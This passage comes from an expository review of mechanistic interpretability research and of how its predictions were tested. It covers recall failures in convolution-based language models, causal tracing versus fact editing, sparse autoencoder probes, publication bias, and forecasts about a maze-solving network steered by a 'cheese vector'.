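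To see whether these designs could match attention, researchers tested them on associative recall. A model receives pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6", followed by "B", and should output "3". Induction heads do the same job. The task is decades older than induction heads, but it became popular with designers after Olsson and colleagues, and an earlier paper from Anthropic, linked recall to in-context learning. H3 and Hyena solved it perfectly at most text lengths, which suggested that they should model language about as well as transformers.

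Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same text. The best convolution-based models still had perplexity up to 2.1 points higher than transformers. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

The team then separated the tokens that a model could predict by recall. These complete a pair that has already appeared in the text but was uncommon in the training data, such as the second "Rice" in an article about Tim Rice. They make up 6.4% of tokens but account for an average of 82% of the gap. The table gives the results for models with about 360 million parameters.

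| Model | Perplexity, all tokens | Perplexity, recall tokens | Perplexity, other tokens | Share of gap due to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 | – |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 | 66% |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 | 98% |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 | 100% |

H3's loss on the recall tokens is 0.88 nats higher than the transformer's. These are 6.4% of all tokens, so they add about 0.056 to its average loss, nearly two thirds of the total difference of 0.09 between the two models. A transformer with 70 million parameters did better on these tokens than a Hyena model 20 times as large.

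### Why the first recall task was too easy

The designers had tested for the right skill, but their task was too unlike real text. The old version has one question, always at the same position, and typically uses fewer than 50 symbols. In real text, a model must recall many things at varying distances, from a vocabulary of thousands of tokens. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a version with several questions. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the model receives A, C, F, E and B, and should output 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

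They trained two-layer models on this task with 8,192 symbols. Attention solved it with only 64 dimensions, whether the sequence had 64 tokens or 512. The convolution-based models exceeded 90% accuracy only when they had at least as many dimensions as the sequence had tokens. This is partly because the weight kⱼ in a convolution depends only on distance, and the distance from a question to its answer changes every time. An attention head finds the answer by its content, so the distance doesn't matter.

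If these models mainly lack recall, adding a little attention where recall is needed should fix them. Arora and colleagues tested this with a simple convolution-based model of about 360 million parameters, with attention in only three layers. When they applied attention only at tokens that had already appeared in the text, perplexity on recall tokens fell from 5.98 without attention to 2.35, close to the transformer's 1.98. When they applied it at random tokens, perplexity was 6.17, no better than without it. A version that learned where to apply attention reached 2.61.

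The comparison with random tokens makes this a good test because it shows that the benefit came from where attention was applied, not merely from having some. The result also supports Olsson and colleagues' view that handling repeated pairs is a large part of what attention contributes on ordinary text. Full attention in the same three layers gave an overall perplexity of 8.59, better than the transformer's 9.44, so mixing the two operations seems to have advantages beyond recall.

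The original recall tasks were therefore a poor guide to language modelling, because they were easy enough that a model could pass them and still fail on real text. A model that failed them was still missing something important. The lesson for designers was to keep some attention or use another operation whose mixing depends on the text's content.

### Which parts of a finding carry over

Before researchers can predict anything about a new network, they have to decide which parts of their explanation should still hold in it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

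- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Position:** they are at a similar depth.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** they work with similar components.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights or activations.

Trott compared the position and development of attention heads that attend to the previous token, which the induction circuit needs. The study covered four sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size, each using a different random seed. In every run, the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the previous token.

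The depth of these heads varied much more than their timing, especially between models of different sizes. It is therefore safer to predict by what point in training a previous-token head will appear than in which layer. However, the larger models developed the heads earlier and more strongly.

These models are all from the same family and were trained on the same data, which is about the easiest case for generalising. The agreement in timing could fail to hold under different training settings, as Howe's first forecasting rule did. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which does not establish what they do.

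InceptionV1 and the mouse resemble each other in function, but nobody has yet shown that their wiring matches. The work on recall also relies on function, since a convolution-based model has no attention heads to compare. Predictions about function can apply to very different systems, but they give little information about the mechanism researchers should find there.

### Independence and the five questions

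Each idea came before its test, but the records of these predictions are weak. Nanda's note and Olah's private forecast became public only after the probe had worked. Schubert's team published their suggestion well in advance, but it was too vague for a test to disprove. Arora and colleagues published their hypothesis about attention together with the results.

The new Othello probe and the selective attention both follow closely from an explanation. Few people would train a linear probe on one player's turns unless they suspected that the network tracked ownership, and if any extra attention helped, the random version should not have failed. Recall is a less distinctive idea than the induction circuit, though, so someone who had never heard of induction heads could have reached the same design. The suggestion about natural vision came from seeing the same detector in several image networks,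 without a theory of why brains should have it.

Few other cases in the field were tested as independently as these. Nanda studied a network that other people had built and overturned their interpretation of it, and one of them then joined him for the follow-up. Teams that had no part in the original interpretability work ran the mouse experiments and the recall experiments.

The tests differed in how far their systems were from the original ones. Nanda used the same network as Li's team, with new labels. Arora and colleagues trained new architectures on ordinary text. The largest change was from InceptionV1 to a mouse's cortex.

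Nanda's probe could have performed as badly as the earlier probes, and attention at repeated tokens could have helped no more than attention at random tokens. The mouse study could also have failed to find two-part neurons, but that would have been a setback only for the neuroscientists.

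## Predictions that failed and predictions registered in advance

A list of confirmed predictions means little unless readers know how many others failed. The failures described so far include Howe's first forecasting rule, which stopped working when the training settings changed, and the claim that induction heads produce most few-shot learning in large models. Three other failures are better known. A failed prediction can show that the proposed mechanism is wrong, that an assumption researchers added to it is wrong, or only that the mechanism lacks a use they hoped it would have.

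### Special coordinates in the residual stream

Every layer of a transformer uses matrices to read from the residual stream and add to it, and these matrices can mix all of the stream's numbers. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would therefore give a network that computes exactly the same function. Researchers at Anthropic inferred that no single coordinate, or position in the list of numbers, should be special. A feature should contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, or about 3% when d is 1,280.

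Tim Dettmers reported that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found the same pattern in a model with 200 million parameters, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. They also measured the kurtosis of the activations, which should be 3 if features point in random directions. It was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random, so the extreme values were specific to the original coordinates.

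The team looked for the cause by elimination. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer, treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions, but the extreme values remained when the team removed that difference. Another possible cause was rounding error. A computer loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes, and a network might avoid this by keeping large features in their own coordinates. But rotating a trained model hardly changed its loss. The team also trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and their streams had a kurtosis of about 3.

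That left Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, as the main suspected cause, though the team held this conclusion only provisionally. Adam scales each weight's updates separately, using running averages for that weight, so it treats the stored coordinates differently from other directions. Later work compared it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler algorithm that scales every weight's update equally. Caples, who worked on that comparison, explains that SGD treats all directions alike, so a model trained with it has no special coordinates unless it happens to start with them, which is extremely unlikely.

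The rotation test confirmed that the architecture treats all directions alike, but the failed prediction refuted the researchers' added assumption that training would too. By Lakatos's standard the failure was productive, because explaining it taught them something new about how training shapes a network.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a language model recalls a fact. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the representation of "Space Needle" until the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring MLP layers in the middle of the network often had a strong effect. When the team changed the weights of one such layer to give the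 Space Needle a new location, the model usually gave the new answer.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, cast doubt on this apparent confirmation. If tracing shows where to edit, editing should work best at the layers where tracing has the strongest effect. The researchers tested this separately for each fact and found almost no relation between tracing effect and editing success. They could often overwrite a fact by editing a layer that tracing had not picked out. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. For one kind, success was related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

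Hase and colleagues refuted the assumption that tracing a fact shows the best place to edit it. Tracing may still correctly show which activations carry a fact while the model answers, but editing changes weights, and a change in one layer can affect the answer through all the later layers. Méloux and colleagues list such a mismatch between what a method measures and what researchers conclude from it as one of four ways that interpretability findings go wrong. Meng's successful edits were weak evidence about where the model stores facts because edits elsewhere would have worked too.

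### Sparse autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. If autoencoder features match the concepts a model uses, a probe that relies on a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. It should therefore do better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which uses the raw activations.

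The ordinary probes did better than the autoencoders, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and moved towards other methods. It kept using autoencoders as a tool because they had been fairly helpful for some tasks, for example finding misleading patterns in datasets.

This was mainly the failure of a hoped-for use, since an autoencoder could find real features and still lose information that the probe needs. But the result counts against the stronger claim that autoencoders recover all the concepts a model uses, because a probe with access to the right concepts should have done well. Knowledge of a model's internals can still help on unfamiliar data. Huang and colleagues successfully predicted errors on such data using features chosen for their causal role.

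### How publishing only the hits inflates success

These three failures are public because researchers chose to publish them. Suppose that researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Their test detects 80% of the true ones, and 5% of the false ones pass by luck. On average, this gives:

- 10 × 0.80 = 8 true hypotheses that pass
- 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false hypotheses that pass

If the researchers publish only the hypotheses that pass, readers see a perfect record, although 87.5% of the hypotheses tested failed. About 36% of the published successes (4.5 of 12.5) are false. If someone tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

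Researchers can greatly reduce false successes by specifying a second test in advance and running it on new data. On average, 6.4 of the 8 true hypotheses pass again, but only about 0.2 of the 4.5 false ones do, so false hypotheses then make up about 3% of the successes.

Readers of interpretability papers can rarely do this calculation because they don't know how many hypotheses the researchers tried. Selection can also happen within a single experiment. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that researchers may watch the results of an intervention as they come in, or change the test to look for suspected failures. An ordinary average then gives a poor idea of how reliable the effect is. Asiaee proposes statistics that remain valid in both cases.

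### Finding structure in an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some points in its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and searched each layer for patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. Many passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the network had learned nothing. The team deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and did not expect these weak correlations to survive such a correction. The simplest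 correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests the usual 5% threshold becomes 0.25% for each.

A probe trained on the random network also predicted review sentiment better than chance. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so a probe can learn which activations go with good reviews. Its success shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the network learned to compute it. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't solve this problem.

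A prediction that a probe will find sentiment in a language model may come true for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. To control for this, researchers can run the same analysis on a trained network and on a random one with the same architecture, and count only the difference. Méloux and colleagues found that, for probes, this removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to find out where a pattern arises, or use a partly trained network to find out when.

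### Forecasts about a maze-solving network

In early 2023, a team led by Alex Turner studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes to find cheese. Other researchers had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Turner's team recorded private predictions during the project. After the first round of experiments, but before publishing any results, Turner invited readers to make their own predictions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which he posted as TurnTrout.

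The questions covered what would attract the mouse to the cheese, whether the network had one goal or several, and how many activations someone would have to edit by hand to send the mouse to a chosen place. Only a handful of readers answered, some only in part, and one had already talked to the team about its results. The team published its findings in a blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), and later in a paper of the same title (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023).

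| Question | Readers' probabilities | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Will the team conclude that the network combines a part that seeks cheese with one that seeks the corner? | 60%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 85% | Broadly yes, but its goals were more complicated than these two |
| Does it have several goals that depend on the situation, rather than one goal or something stranger? | 15%, 20%, 60% | Yes, in the team's judgement |
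| Can someone send the mouse to a range of places by editing at most 0.01% of activations? | 1%, 10%, 15%, 35%, 40% | Often, by editing one activation in 32,768, but some places were hard to reach |

The full version of the last question required this to work in at least 75% of mazes, although some readers answered an earlier version. The edit used one of 11 channels that track the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations, and setting one of them to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze. That one activation is 0.003% of those in the layer, so the readers had underestimated how large an effect such a small edit could have.

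The edit gave only partial control, however. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability of a correct step towards the target was 0.65 with one channel edited and 0.70 with all 11. If every step had a 0.70 probability of being correct, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a mistake less than 3% of the time. Whether the forecast came true therefore depends on how reliably the edit must steer the mouse to count as sending it somewhere.

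Another reader was 75% confident that the team would not be able to send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. When the reader asked about this, Turner guessed success rates of about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but had not measured either. Turner also said that the team did not have answers to all its questions and had included some of them to avoid revealing its findings, so nobody can calculate an overall score for the forecasters.

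### What attracted the mouse to the cheese

The forecasts about the mouse's behaviour are easier to check. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a fork. Three distances predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would reach the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when:

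- the cheese was close to the fork in a straight line
- the cheese was close to the fork along the path
- the cheese was close to the corner in a straight line

One reader had given these effects probabilities of 70%, 73% and 90%. The same reader gave a 92% probability that the path distance from the cheese to the corner would matter in the same way after controlling for the other factors. The distance had the predicted effect when analyzed alone, but when the other factors were included, its effect had the opposite sign and was unstable.

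Turner had also predicted the first effect before the project, based on shard theory, which holds that training with rewards produces several goals, each active in situations like those that led to reward before. A mouse whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly should consider the length of the path, not the straight-line distance. The result fits the prediction, though Mini and colleagues are less confident about the effect of straight-line distance than about that of path distance. The two distances are strongly correlated, and dropping either from the calculation lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

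Some of the team's expectations failed. They had expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese at a fork far from the corner, because this was less like its training. Their first analysis showed the opposite, and a more careful one suggested that the effect was a statistical artefact. They had also proposed that the 11 channels mattered only because they tracked the cheese's location. If so, replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze with cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behaviour. The replacement changed the most likely move at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes, compared with 40% when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, so the explanation was only approximately right.

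Turner did not record a prediction before trying the single-activation edit, the project's most striking result. One reader of the forecasting post argued that the team could explain away a wrong forecast and keep whichever assumption it liked best, unless it also wrote down what it expected if each assumption was false.

### A blind test on 14 other networks

A later forecast was much cleaner. The team had found that subtracting a "cheese vector" from the network's activations made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. This vector is the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze, measured with the mouse at the start. They had developed the method on one of 15 networks, each trained with the cheese limited to an area of a different size.

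Turner avoided looking at results from the other 14 networks and recorded an 80% probability that the method would clearly work on at least seven of them. It worked on 12. Another network rarely went towards the cheese, so the result was ambiguous, and the last never went out of its way for cheese.

The forecast meets the strict standard on timing and uses new networks, though they had the same architecture and task as the original. Turner judged success by looking at the mouse's movements, so he could have been somewhat generous. The forecast also tested a method of control more than an explanation, since Turner says he doesn't understand why the method works. For example, subtracting the cheese vector made the original network avoid the cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse seek the cheese more.

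Turner then asked readers whether similar vectors would work in language models. One reader gave a "love" vector an 80% chance of working and a vector for speaking French 85%. The team steered GPT-2 with a "love" vector but failed to find a French one in about an hour of trying. Another reader then got GPT-2 to produce broken French with a cruder method. The forecast was loosely worded, so it is hard to say whether this result confirmed it.

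### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026), proposes making registration a routine part of the work. The procedure, called Predict-Intervene-Validate, has three stages:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the mechanism, register the exact test before generating the test data, and run it blind on networks that played no part in forming the idea.
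2. **Intervene.** Alter the mechanism directly, with controls, and check how the effect changes with the size of the alteration.
3. **Validate.** Test whether the claim still holds under unfamiliar conditions, without readjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in a hidden state. The proposed mechanism involved dimensions of that state that do not vary with the input. Predictions based on it had an AUC of 0.97 on 300 new networks. At the threshold registered in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they identified 92.0% of the positive cases. Altering the mechanism broke it in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

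Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 did not meet their registered thresholds. If Bugaud had published only the other two, readers would have seen two successes in two attempts.

So far, only its inventor has tested this procedure, and only on very small networks. It is also designed for claims about populations of networks, and nobody can train 300 copies of a large commercial model to test a claim about planning. Researchers could instead register predictions about how a single model will respond to new prompts, but the results would show only how that model behaves.

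### Why exploration has to come first

Many interpretability researchers would reply that the field is too young for registered tests to be the norm. A registered test requires a definite hypothesis, and researchers have to look inside a network before they know what there is to explain. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article on circuits in image networks, compares interpretability to early microscopy, when people drew what they saw long before they had a theory of cells.

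The maze project supports this reply. The blog post describes how Peli Grietzer found the first cheese-tracking channel by looking through channels one by one, and the cheese vector was the first edit the team tried. Turner's questions to readers were specific because the team had already done many of the experiments. A rule that allowed only registered experiments would probably have prevented most of these discoveries, and researchers might have registered trivial predictions to be sure they would pass.

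But this argument is about the order of the work, and it doesn't justify presenting exploratory results as confirmed predictions. Registering a prediction can also take little effort once there is something to test. For the blind test of the cheese vector, Turner only had to write down a probability before examining 14 networks.
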